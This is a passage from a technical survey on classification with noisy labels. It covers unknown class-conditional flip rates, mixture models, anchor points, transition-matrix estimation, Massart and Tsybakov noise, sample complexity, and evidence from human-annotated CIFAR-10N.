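| Threshold with expert labels for 10 percent of the noisy data | 0.040 |
| All 5,000 labels clean | 0.039 |

The random-label version is the fairest test of the threshold because it uses no clean labels beyond the first 500, whereas the expert version doubles that number. The random-label version still removes nearly all of the avoidable loss. Zhu, Zhang and Ren also tried experts without a budget and report near-ideal results once τ reaches 0.25. But with these rates, that margin covers every example with η between about 0.08 and 0.92, so the experts would be relabelling everything except the easy cases.

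They also applied the method to 26,684 chest X-rays, using labels for signs of pneumonia that software had extracted from medical records. Radiologists had separately reviewed the images, and 12.6 percent of the software's labels were wrong. They used 70 percent of the images as noisy training data, 10 percent as the audited sample and 20 percent as the test set.

Training on the noisy labels alone gave an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.815 for the audited sample alone. The AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. But the F₁ score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.373, compared with 0.504 for the audited sample. This would be expected if the noise shifts the threshold but keeps the patients in the same order, because the AUC depends only on the order, while F₁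 also depends on the threshold. The shifted threshold with random labels raised F₁ to 0.565 and left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.860. Training on entirely clean labels gave an F₁ of 0.574 and an AUC of 0.870.

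## Flip rates that depend on the class, with the rates unknown

Few clinics know how often their records are wrong. A clinic without an audited sample has to estimate both flip rates from the noisy records, and many different pairs of rates may fit those records.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a clinic with unlimited records finds that η̃, the chance of a positive record, ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across its patients. The records may be accurate. Then η equals η̃, no patient's attributes determine the diagnosis with certainty, and the best rule predicts flu where η̃ is above 0.5. But η could also range from 0 to 1, with the clerk flipping labels at rates ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. The best rule then predicts flu where η̃ is above 0.4.

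Both worlds have the same P(X) and the same η̃, so they produce the same noisy distribution. The best prediction differs between them for every patient with η̃ between 0.4 and 0.5, and no number of noisy records can show which world is the true one.

Solving for the clean probability gives η = (η̃ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which lies between 0 and 1 for every patient as long as ρ₋ is at most 0.1 and ρ₊ is at most 0.3. Any pair of rates within these limits could be the true one. The corresponding thresholds on η̃ range from 0.35 (when ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0) to 0.55 (when ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.1). Whichever pair is true, "no flu" should be predicted for a patient with η̃ below 0.35, and "flu" for one with η̃ above 0.55. For patients in between, the prediction depends on the unknown rates, so the clinic needs a further assumption.

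### Noisy classes as mixtures

The usual assumption is easier to state in terms of what each noisy class contains. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) starts from a problem in nuclear safeguards. A detector picks up both neutrons and gamma rays, and physicists want to tell them apart by the shape of the electrical pulse. They cannot get a pure training sample of either particle, so each sample mixes the two in unknown proportions.

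Write P₁ and P₀ for the distributions of the attributes among true positives and true negatives. The distributions among recorded positives and recorded negatives are then

P̃₁ = (1−α)P₁ + αP₀ and P̃₀ = (1−β)P₀ + βP₁.

In the model of mutually contaminated distributions, α is the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and β is the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. Bayes' rule gives these shares from the flip rates as α = (1−π)ρ₋/π̃ and β = πρ₊/(1−π̃), where π is the share of positives among the clean labels and π̃ is the share among the noisy labels. In the flu clinic, where π = 0.32, flip rates of ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1 give π̃ = 0.292, α = 0.233 and β = 0.136.

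Menon and colleagues conclude from this conversion that class-conditional noise is a special case of mutual contamination. Iacovissi and colleagues accept the conversion but disagree that it makes one model a special case of the other. A flip kernel maps a clean label to a noisy one, whereas the mixing weights map a noisy class to the clean classes it contains and leave π̃ unspecified. No single Markov kernel acting on P expresses the mixing-weight definition, so Iacovissi and colleagues regard the two models as equivalent for some parameter values but not comparable in general.

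At the flu clinic in summer, when only 8 percent of patients have flu, the same clerk with the same flip rates produces α = 0.62 and β = 0.03. One flipping process therefore corresponds to many pairs of mixing weights, depending on how common flu is.

The dispute is about what counts as a model. Menon and colleagues are right if a model is a set of possible pairs of clean and noisy distributions, and the containment is then strict. For example, mutual contamination allows a noisy sample in which both classes are pure but their proportions are wrong. Flipping labels cannot produce such a sample because it leaves P(X) unchanged. Iacovissi and colleagues are right if a model is instead a mechanism that acts on whatever clean distribution it is given.

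One can also convert mixtures into flips if one is free to choose the clean distribution. Scott and Zhang do this for data that come in bags, where the learner knows only the share of positives in each bag. For example, if two bags of equal size have 80 and 30 percent positives, every item in the first can be given a positive noisy label and every item in the second a negative one. The pooled data then have 55 percent positives, and the flip rates are ρ₊ = 0.15/0.55 ≈ 0.27 and ρ₋ = 0.10/0.45 ≈ 0.22. The 55 percent results from the pooling and need not match the share of positives in any real population.

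### Irreducibility and anchor points

Scott, Blanchard and Handy introduced the standard assumption, mutual irreducibility, in 2013. It requires that neither clean class be a mixture containing the other, so P₀ cannot equal γP₁ + (1−γ)Q for any positive γ and any distribution Q, and the same holds with P₀ and P₁ swapped. Blanchard and colleagues show that this is equivalent to η coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. If η never exceeded 0.9, for example, there would be at least one ninth as many true negatives as true positives wherever there are true positives, so some fixed share of the negatives would have exactly the same distribution as the positives.

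Two normal distributions with different means and equal variances are mutually irreducible. If the variances differ, the wider distribution always contains a share of the narrower one, but this share shrinks very fast as the means move apart.

An anchor point is an attribute value at which η equals 0 or 1. Assuming that each class has one is slightly stronger than assuming irreducibility, which requires only that η come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

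In the example of the two worlds, the irreducible solution is the corner of the rectangle with the highest flip rates, 0.3 and 0.1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that exactly one irreducible solution exists when the two noisy classes differ. This solution, which they call maximal denoising, has the most contamination that the data allow and the greatest total variation distance between the clean classes. To assume irreducibility is to attribute as much of the uncertainty as possible to recording errors.

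Irreducibility can fail, as it does at the flu clinic, where η runs only from 0.05 to 0.90. With true rates of 0.3 and 0.1, η̃ runs from 0.13 to 0.64, and a clinic that assumed irreducibility would infer rates of 0.36 and 0.13. The damage is small here because the threshold depends only on the difference between the rates. It becomes 0.385 instead of 0.4, and no group of patients falls between the two. But in the world with accurate records, the clinic would infer noise that isn't there and predict flu for patients who are more likely not to have it.

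Blanchard and colleagues also argue that irreducibility is necessary, in a limited sense, for procedures that take any two different noisy distributions and return clean ones. Such a procedure must return the irreducible solution if it treats the classes symmetrically, its estimated proportions change continuously with the true ones, and adding a little contamination to distributions it treats as clean does not change its output. A less general procedure, such as one that assumes both classes are normal, can do without irreducibility.

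### Reading the rates off the extremes

Where η is 0, every positive record is a mistake, so η̃ equals ρ₋. Where η is 1, η̃ equals 1 − ρ₊. Under irreducibility, therefore,

ρ₋ = min η̃ and ρ₊ = 1 − max η̃,

with limits in place of the minimum and maximum if η only approaches 0 and 1. The clean share of positives follows as (π̃ − min η̃)/(max η̃ − min η̃). Menon and colleagues and Liu and Tao arrived at these estimators independently.

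The extremes of an estimated function are sensitive to estimation errors, and Menon and colleagues warn that the model must be flexible. A linear logistic regression can output probabilities near 1 for extreme attributes however noisy the labels are, which would put the estimate of ρ₊ near zero. Menon and colleagues also recommend computing the extremes on fresh data and perhaps using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead, to limit the influence of outliers. In their tests with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.4, a classifier using estimated rates had an error of 10.8 percent on a spam dataset, compared with 10.3 percent for one given the true rates. On handwritten digits the two errors were nearly equal, at about 4.1 percent.

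Blanchard and colleagues had less success with the same idea. On a task with handwritten 3s and 8s, where 25 percent of one noisy class was contamination, the percentile method estimated 5.6 percent and their preferred method estimated 25.7 percent. The preferred method searches for a region of attribute values where one noisy class is as rare as possible relative to the other, and uses confidence limits to avoid regions where the class is rare only by chance. They note that other teams had better results with different estimators of η̃, so the comparison reflects their estimator as much as the percentile idea.

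### How fast the estimates converge

Irreducibility guarantees that the noisy distribution determines the flip rates, but not that a sample of any given size will reveal them. Suppose η̃ runs from 0.1 to 0.7 among ordinary patients, and a rare group makes up a fraction q of the population. If η̃ is 0.9 in the rare group, then ρ₊ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it is 0.7 there, ρ₊ is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4. A clinic with far fewer than 1/q records probably has none from the rare group and so cannot tell the two cases apart. Because q can be arbitrarily small, no estimator can converge at a fixed rate for all irreducible distributions.

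A stronger condition again guarantees a rate of convergence. Suppose each class has a region of positive probability where no other class occurs, and the learner searches a family of regions that has finite VC dimension and includes suitable ones. The error in the estimated proportions then shrinks like √(log n/n), where n is the number of records, so estimating the flip rates takes little more data than learning the classifier.

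In intermediate problems, η approaches 0 and 1 only gradually, in the sparse tails of the attribute distribution. In *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, Reeve and Kabán (2019) found the minimax rate for such problems up to logarithmic factors. This is the best rate that any method can guarantee over the whole class of problems. Their parameter τ measures how quickly η nears its limits as the density of patients falls. In one of their examples, a single attribute x has density ½e^(−|x|), and η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−τx)).

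For problems with the smoothness and tails of that example, the excess risk falls like n^(−r), where r is the smaller of 1/2 and 2τ/(3τ+1). When τ is at least 1, r is 1/2, which is also the best possible exponent with clean labels, so not knowing the flip rates doesn't change the exponent. When τ is 1/4, r is 2/7, and halving the excess risk takes about 11 times as many records instead of four times as many. In general, 2τ/(3τ+1) is replaced by τb(a+1)/(τ(2b+d)+b), where d is the dimension, b is the smoothness of η, and a larger a means that fewer patients have η close to one half.

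The proof of the lower limit refines the two-worlds argument. Reeve and Kabán construct two distributions with nearly identical η̃, but for a large share of patients the clean probability is above one half in one distribution and below it in the other. If a sample is too small to tell the distributions apart, a classifier trained on it must make many wrong predictions in one of them.

Their algorithm reaches this limit with nearest neighbours. For each patient and each k, it averages the labels of the k closest records and subtracts a margin of √(ln(4n/δ)/k), where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. It then takes the maximum over all patients and all k. The margin is needed because in sparse regions a few labels can produce a very high average by chance. The algorithm does not require τ or any of the other parameters as input.

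### Balanced error and AUC

For some goals the flip rates do not matter. The balanced error of a classifier is the average of its false positive rate F (the share of true negatives it calls positive) and its false negative rate M (the share of true positives it misses). Measured on noisy labels, the two rates are

F̃ = (1−β)F + β(1−M) and M̃ = (1−α)M + α(1−F),

because each noisy class is a mixture of the clean ones. Adding the equations and dividing by two gives

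noisy balanced error = (1−α−β) × clean balanced error + (α+β)/2.

As long as α + β is below one, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on noisy data also has the lowest on clean data. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, ordinary error on noisy labels favours the worse of the flu clinic's two rules, but balanced error ranks them correctly:

| Rule | Clean balanced error | Noisy balanced error |
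|---|---|---|
| Flu if fever | 0.169 | 0.291 |
| Flu if fever and cough | 0.233 | 0.332 |

The same linear relation holds for the AUC. If we draw one recorded positive and one recorded negative, both labels are right with probability (1−α)(1−β), and the recorded positive then scores higher with probability AUC. Both labels are wrong with probability αβ, and the recorded positive then scores higher with probability 1−AUC. Otherwise both cases come from the same true class, and the probability is one half. The AUC on the recorded labels is therefore (1−α−β) × AUC + (α+β)/2.

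This is convenient for choosing a classifier but can mislead anyone who takes the numbers at face value. With the clinic's α and β, a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.75 on noisy test data. Noisy labels are also unreliable for checking a limit on a single error rate. The fever rule has a false positive rate of 8.8 percent, but the rate measured with noisy labels is 17.8 percent.

Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error is essentially the only measure of its kind with this immunity when α, β and π can all vary freely. The classifier that minimizes it predicts "positive" where η exceeds π. These are the same points where η̃ exceeds π̃, and π̃ is easy to estimate by counting noisy labels. Their guarantee requires more data as the noise increases, because the bound on the clean excess error grows by a factor of 1/(1−α−β).

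Minimizing balanced error is also a different goal from minimizing the total number of mistakes. A clinic that minimizes balanced error predicts flu for every patient whose chance of flu is above the average of 32 percent. To make the fewest mistakes overall, it must use a threshold of one half on η, and the problem of the two worlds returns. Balanced error is the more natural target when the share of positives will change between training and use, which is one reason Scott and Zhang adopt it for data in bags.

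### Several classes

With K classes, the flip rates form a K × K transition matrix T, whose entry T(i, j) is the chance that an example of true class j receives label i. The vector of noisy class probabilities at x is T times the vector of clean ones. At an anchor point for class j, the clean vector is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, so the noisy vector is the j-th column of T. The standard method trains a model of the noisy probabilities, finds the example with the highest predicted probability of label j, and uses the predicted probabilities for that example as the j-th column.

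The weakness of this estimate is its dependence on the prediction at one point. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, note that the error of such a prediction can shrink as slowly as n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of examples, s the smoothness of the class probabilities and d the number of attributes. At that rate, with s = 1 and ten attributes, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples.

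They replace the point with a region. For each class j, they train a score on half of the data to separate label j from all other labels. They use the other half to choose a cutoff on that score that makes label j as common as possible among the accepted examples, while accepting at least a minimum number of examples. They then estimate column j by the label frequencies among the accepted examples. Averaging over a region avoids the need for an accurate probability at any single point.

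With probability at least 1−δ, the error in column j is at most

C(R + ε) + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m),

where m is the number of accepted examples, R is the smallest achievable share of other true classes in a region of the required size, and ε measures how far the chosen region falls short of the best one. The constant C is 2 divided by the gap between T(j, j) and the next largest entry in its row. Accepting fewer examples reduces R but increases the second term. If η never gets near 1 for some class, R stays positive, and so does the bias.

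The guarantee is conservative. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, C is 3.3 for the positive class. If 2 percent of the accepted examples are true negatives, the bound on the bias is 0.067, but the actual bias is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. De Juan and colleagues describe their result as the first finite-sample guarantee for estimating the transition matrix. For two classes, Reeve and Kabán's bound on the extremes of η̃ already implies such a guarantee, so the main advances are handling more than two classes and allowing any binary classifier.

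T can sometimes be determined without anchor points. The appendix to *DELTA* (2025), a method for training image generators on weak labels, assumes that the clean probability vectors are "sufficiently scattered". With three or more classes, these vectors can enclose enough of the space of possible vectors to determine T even if none of them assigns probability 1 to a class. With two classes, the condition reduces to η reaching both 0 and 1.

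### Repeated labels

A clinic can also ask several people to label each patient. If the records are perfect, repeated labels always agree, so two labels per patient are enough to distinguish the two worlds described at the start, but measuring the flip rates requires more than two.

Suppose each label at the flu clinic is independently wrong with probability 0.3 for patients with flu and 0.1 for patients without it. If each patient gets two labels, both are positive for 16.4 percent of patients and exactly one is positive for 25.7 percent. Flip rates of 0.44 and 0, with 52 percent of patients having flu, would give the same figures. A third label distinguishes the two explanations, because all three labels are positive for 11.0 percent of patients under the true rates and 9.2 percent under the alternative.

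Liu, Cheng and Zhang proved that three labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the transition matrix, even when each attribute value has its own matrix. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces the argument. The labels must be independent given the true class and "informative", meaning that the matrix has full rank. Sufficiency follows from a theorem of Kruskal, which for three observations requires their ranks to add up to at least 2K + 2, where K is the number of classes. The ranks of three full-rank labels add up to 3K, which is enough whenever K is at least 2. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops the full-rank assumption and reaches a less optimistic conclusion about how many labels are necessary.

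When the flip rates are the same for every patient in a class, two labels per patient can be enough, because the attributes serve as the third observation. Let u = 1 − ρ₊ and v = ρ₋ be the chances of a positive label for truly positive and truly negative patients. The chance that both labels are positive at x is then (u+v)η̃(x) − uv. This is a straight line in η̃, so any two groups of patients with different values of η̃ determine its slope and intercept, which give both flip rates even if no patient is a certain case. At the clinic, the line is 0.8η̃ − 0.07, which gives u = 0.7 and v = 0.1.

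The extra observations can be labels for something else. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) studies data where each example has several tags. It proves that one tag's error rates can be identified using the noisy versions of two others, if all three noisy tags are independent given the first tag's true value.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy in practice. If three radiologists all miss the same faint shadows, their labels agree, and the calculation overestimates their accuracy.

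## Flip rates that depend on the instance

A radiologist misreads a faint shadow more often than an obvious one, so the chance of a wrong label varies from scan to scan. In the instance-dependent model, the flip rates ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) are functions of the attributes, and the learner knows neither function. (Errors in the attributes can have the same effect when the inputs are uniformly distributed.)

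### Why some restriction is necessary

When the flip rates were constant, it was enough that they added up to less than one. The usual extension requires ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every x. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, call this "bounded total noise", and Zhu, Zhang and Ren still assume it in 2026. It ensures that η̃(x) and the two flip rates at x together determine η(x).

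For a learner who does not know the rates, the condition rules out almost nothing. Suppose 40 percent of the records for patients with fever are positive. Flip rates of ρ₊ = 0.58 and ρ₋ = 0.22 give this figure if 90 percent of those patients have flu, and rates of 0.15 and 0.35 give it if only 10 percent do. Both pairs add up to less than one, and a suitable pair exists for every η and every η̃ strictly between 0 and 1. Since the rates can differ at each x, a learner who knows such a noisy distribution exactly still cannot determine the best prediction for any patient.

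Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error in terms of relative signal strength, which is zero wherever the most likely noisy label differs from the most likely clean one. Suppose the signal strength may be zero for a share q of the cases and exceeds κ for the rest. With K classes and n examples, for every method that learns only from noisy data, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess risk is at least q(K−1)/K plus a term of order 1/(κ√n). For two classes and q = 1, the first term is one half, which is no better than random guessing.

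### Bounded noise and Tsybakov noise

The two standard restrictions assume that a fixed rule f determines every true label and that each x has a single flip rate ρ(x). Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, ρ(x) never exceeds some limit ρ_b below one half. Random classification noise is the special case where ρ(x) equals ρ_b everywhere. Sloan studied an equivalent model in 1988, in which each label is correct with probability 1−ρ_b and an adversary chooses it otherwise. The models are equivalent because the adversary can produce any flip rate from 0 to ρ_b by choosing how often to leave the label correct.

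Tsybakov noise allows flip rates arbitrarily close to one half, as long as such cases are rare. For some constant C and some α between 0 and 1, it requires

P(|η̃(x) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

When α is close to 1, very noisy cases are so rare that the Tsybakov model resembles bounded noise, and when α is close to 0, the model hardly restricts the noise. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) illustrates the difference between Tsybakov and bounded noise with logistic regression, where a score of zero means a fifty-fifty label. Bounded noise requires all scores to be at least a fixed distance from zero, while Tsybakov noise requires only that few scores be close to it.

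Both models leave the Bayes classifier unchanged. The noisy label is positive with probability 1−ρ(x) > 1/2 where f(x) = 1, and with probability ρ(x) < 1/2 where f(x) = 0. The more likely noisy label is therefore the true one, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

A mistake is harder to detect where the noise is high, because a wrong prediction at x raises the disagreement with noisy labels by only 1−2ρ(x). Under bounded noise this is at least 1−2ρ_b, so a classifier's clean error is at most its noisy excess risk divided by 1−2ρ_b. Under Tsybakov noise, there is no such constant. Suppose a single attribute x is uniform between −1 and 1, the true label is positive when x is above zero, and ρ(x) = (1−|x|)/2. The average flip rate is 25 percent, and α is ½. A classifier with its threshold at 0.1 instead of 0 misclassifies 5 percent of cases, but its disagreement rate is only 0.25 percentage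 points above the minimum. If the flip rate were 25 percent everywhere, it would be 2.5 points above the minimum. In general, the clean error under Tsybakov noise can be as large as a constant times the noisy excess risk raised to the power α.

### How many examples it takes

Under bounded noise, ERM over a class of VC dimension d that contains the true rule reaches a noisy excess risk of ε with a sample of order d·ln(1/ε)/(ε(1−2ρ_b)). *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) uses this standard bound. To get a clean error of ε, the learner needs a noisy excess risk of (1−2ρ_b)ε, so the factor 1/(1−2ρ_b) in the sample size becomes 1/(1−2ρ_b)². Up to a logarithmic factor, this matches the sample size for random flips at the constant rate ρ_b, so letting the rate vary below ρ_b adds little to the sample size.

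The best rate under Tsybakov noise was an open problem for twenty years. In 2006 Massart and Nédélec proved an upper bound for ERM and a lower bound for all methods, which differed by a logarithmic factor. In August 2026 Hanneke and colleagues closed the gap with an algorithm whose noisy excess risk, with probability at least 1−δ, is at most a constant times

((d + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α))

once n is large enough. This matches the lower bound up to a constant that depends on C and α. The required sample grows like 1/ε^(2−α), between the 1/ε of bounded noise and the 1/ε² of arbitrary noise. In the example with α = ½, the noisy excess risk falls like n^(−2/3). The resulting guarantee for the clean error falls only like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples.

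The algorithm divides the attribute space by noise level. It looks for pairs of rules whose disagreement rates are both close to the minimum but whose predictions differ in many cases. Two such rules can differ widely only where the labels are close to coin tosses, so the algorithm moves those cases to a noisier region. After about log log(n/d) rounds, it returns a rule from the class whose disagreement rate is near the minimum in every region. Hanneke and colleagues find it surprising that a single rule from the class is enough, because with clean labels no method restricted to such rules can always achieve the optimal rate. Searching over pairs of rules would be impractical for most classes, so the result establishes how many examples are needed but not how much computing time.

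Bounded noise turns out to be more expensive when a learner has several sources of data. Suppose k hospitals share the same best rule but have different patients, and each wants a classifier within ε of the lowest possible error. With clean labels, the hospitals need about (d+k)/ε examples in total, so each extra hospital adds little. Hanashiro and colleagues proved in February 2026 that this fails under bounded noise. Even at a constant flip rate of 25 percent, the total is at least of order

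d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term is the number of examples needed for checking. A rule trained on the pooled records works well at most of the hospitals, but the learner has to find out which ones. With clean labels, a good rule makes almost no mistakes, so about 1/ε examples per hospital are enough to check it. With noisy labels, the learner has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 25 percent from one of 25 percent plus ε, which takes about 1/ε² examples per hospital, unless it learns that hospital's rule from scratch instead. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 600,000 examples for 50 hospitals, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, compared with 105,000 with clean labels.

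If the flip rates also vary within hospitals, each hospital's lowest achievable disagreement rate is unknown. Matching it adds a term of order k√d/ε to the sample size, which is the largest of the three terms when d exceeds 1/ε² and k exceeds √d. Learning from a single source therefore requires similar sample sizes under random and bounded noise, but learning from many sources can require very different ones.

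### Linear classifiers and computing time

ERM is usually intractable for linear classifiers, so in practice what matters is how well an efficient algorithm can do. For random flips, polynomial-time algorithms have existed since the 1990s. Kearns's conversion of statistical queries does not work under bounded noise, because it uses a single flip rate to recover the clean answers. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that, until recently, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could get the error down to 49 percent even with flip rates of at most 1 percent.

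Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first such algorithm. It starts from a convex loss. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x, and the loss is (1−λ)|w·x| if the prediction disagrees with the recorded label and −λ|w·x| if it agrees, with λ set to about ρ_b. If e(x) is the chance of disagreement at x, the expected loss there is

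(e(x) − λ)·|w·x|.

Under random flips at rate λ, the expected loss at a point is zero where the classifier is right and positive where it is wrong, so no weights do better than the true ones. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to this loss because, like the unhinged loss, it does not level off at zero for large margins. Under bounded noise, however, a correct prediction at a point with a low flip rate has a negative expected loss, which grows more negative with distance from the boundary. A bad classifier can therefore gain more on distant, nearly noise-free points than it loses elsewhere. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for every convex function of the margin, there is a distribution with bounded noise on which the minimizer is no better than guessing.

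Their algorithm therefore keeps only some of the minimizer's predictions. The true classifier has a negative expected loss when λ is slightly above ρ_b, so the minimizer does too. A negative loss implies that, for some distance T, the minimizer's average disagreement rate on points with |w·x| of at least T is below λ. The algorithm finds such a T from the data, keeps the predictions for those points, removes the points and repeats the process on the rest. The final hypothesis is a list of linear classifiers, each applied to its own region.

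The algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees an error of at most ρ_b + ε on noisy labels. Suppose 5 percent of patients have a flip rate of 0.2 and all other labels are correct. The true rule then disagrees with 1 percent of the labels, but the algorithm guarantees only that it disagrees with at most about 20 percent. Its clean error could be as high as 21 percent, and more data would not improve that guarantee. Under random flips at a uniform rate ρ_b, the same guarantee would force the clean error to zero as ε shrinks, because every classifier disagrees with at least a share ρ_b of the labels.

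An efficient algorithm probably can't do much better. According to Hanashiro and colleagues, Chen, Koehler, Moitra and Yau proved in 2020 that statistical-query algorithms need more than polynomial resources to match the error of the best classifier. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, cite later work as strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat ρ_b + ε. This evidence concerns arbitrary distributions of the attributes, and polynomial-time algorithms can reach the optimum when the attributes are uniform on a sphere.

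Two groups independently reduced the number of examples needed to learn classifiers with a margin, meaning that every point lies at least a distance γ from the true boundary. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, and Diakonikolas and Zarifis both reach an error of ρ_b + ε with about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, where the previous best was 1/(γ⁴ε³). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 40,000 examples instead of 80 million. An algorithm with unlimited computing time would need about 2,000.

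Both methods stop distant points from dominating the loss by dividing each point's loss by its distance from the current classifier's boundary, which is fixed during each update. They also limit the weight of points closer than about γ. Dividing (e(x) − λ)|w·x| by |w·x| itself would leave e(x) − λ, which is the 0–1 loss minus a constant, and minimizing that is not a convex problem. Both methods produce a single linear classifier instead of a list.

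The new sample size equals the best known for efficient algorithms under random flips, and there is evidence that efficient algorithms need 1/ε² examples even in that easier case. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore subtitle their paper "Massart is No Harder than Random". The subtitle is accurate for the number of examples needed to reach error ρ_b + ε. However, ρ_b is the best possible error under random flips, while the best possible error under bounded noise may be far lower.

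### When the best answer on noisy data is also right for clean data

The results so far assume that a fixed rule determines the true labels. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan allow inherent uncertainty as well, so that η(x) can take any value. If both classes have the same flip rate ρ(x) at each x, then

η̃(x) − ½ = (1−2ρ(x))(η(x) − ½),

and η̃ is above one half exactly where η is. A method that approaches the lowest possible error on noisy data therefore does so on clean data too. If no flip rate exceeds ρ_b < ½, the factor 1/(1−2ρ_b) again limits its clean excess risk.

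This guarantee compares the learner with the best of all classifiers. In a restricted class, the noise can change which rule is best, because errors at noisy points count for less. Ghosh and collaborators proved that the rule that minimizes noisy risk has a clean risk of at most the lowest clean risk in the class divided by 1−2ρ_b. If the best rule has a clean risk of 5 percent and the flip rate reaches 0.4 for some patients, the learner's rule could have a clean risk of up to 25 percent. If the class contains a rule with zero clean risk, that rule also minimizes noisy risk.

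Only the threshold of one half has this protection. A clinic that wants to predict flu whenever η exceeds 0.1 has to use a threshold of 0.1 + 0.8ρ(x) on η̃. This threshold is 0.1 for a patient with a flip rate of 0 and 0.34 for one with a flip rate of 0.3, so the clinic needs to know each patient's flip rate. For the same reason, balanced error loses the immunity it had under class-conditional noise.

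Ranking can fail even when classification succeeds. At the flu clinic, η is 0.90 for patients with fever and cough and 0.60 for those with fever alone. If the first group has a flip rate of 0.4 and the second has no flipped labels, then η̃ is 0.58 for the first and 0.60 for the second. Both groups still get the right prediction, but the noisy data rank them in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues prove that noise preserves the order if the flip rates are highest where η is close to one half and fall as η approaches 0 or 1, provided that ρ₊ − ρ₋ does not increase with η. The best ranking by AUC on noisy data is then also the best on clean data. The example violates the condition because the flip rate is higher in the group whose η is further from one half.

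For data of this kind, they recommend the Isotron, an algorithm that learns both a linear score and an increasing function from scores to probabilities. It does not require knowledge of how the flip rate depends on the score. When they flipped about 45 percent of the labels in a task with handwritten 6s and 7s, mostly near the boundary, the Isotron classified 81 percent of clean test cases correctly, compared with 69 percent for a regularized least-squares classifier. With 16 percent of labels flipped, both classified about 99 percent correctly.

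Zhu and colleagues, whose paper has the subtitle "Ignorance Is Bliss", extend the analysis to many classes and to noise that changes some of the best predictions. If the signal strength exceeds κ except for a share q of cases, ERM on noisy labels has an expected clean excess risk of at most

q + a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithms.

Here V is the Natarajan dimension of the hypothesis class, which generalizes the VC dimension to more than two labels. The hypothesis class must contain the Bayes classifier of the noisy distribution. Apart from its dependence on V, this bound nearly matches the lower limit given earlier, so no method that learns from noisy labels alone can do much better in the worst case.

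Ignoring the noise is close to optimal only for learners with no other information about it. Under class-conditional noise with unequal rates, for example, the share q includes the patients whom a shifted threshold would classify correctly, but a clinic must know the rates to shift the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues also give the exact conditions under which noise leaves every best prediction unchanged. If a fixed rule determines the true labels, each class's most likely recorded label must be the correct one at every x. With ten classes, this can hold even when almost 90 percent of the labels are wrong. For the guarantee to cover every clean distribution, the errors at each x must be spread evenly over the wrong classes and the correct label must remain the most likely, but the error rate may vary with x. For two classes, this means ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) must be equal and below one half, so the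 sufficient condition from 2016 is also necessary.

### The errors of human annotators

The main evidence on which model fits real annotators comes from CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected three labels per image from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned a base rate of three cents for ten images. They did not use the original labels to accept or reject answers, and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. They then made five sets of labels:

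| Label set | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| First, second and third answers | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 9.0% |
| "Worst": a wrong answer wherever at least one exists | 40.2% |

If the three answers were independent and every image equally hard, about 44 percent of the images would have at least one wrong answer. The actual figure is 40 percent, so errors cluster on the same images. Some clustering would arise even under class-conditional noise, because some classes are harder than others.

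To test whether label noise was class-conditional, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each true class into five groups by feature similarity and estimated how often each group received each label. Under class-conditional noise, these rates would differ between groups of the same class only by chance. The researchers compared the rates with those for synthetic labels that had the same average error rates for each class, and rejected the class-conditional model with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. This p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats ten altered copies of the same images as separate observations.

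A standard network classified 78 percent of test images correctly after training on the "worst" human labels, and 9 percentage points more after training on the synthetic labels. The gap was only 0.3 points for DivideMix, a method that separates probably clean labels from probably wrong ones during training, and 1.2 points for the standard network on CIFAR-100. The class-conditional model is therefore wrong for these annotators, but how much this matters depends on the method and the task.

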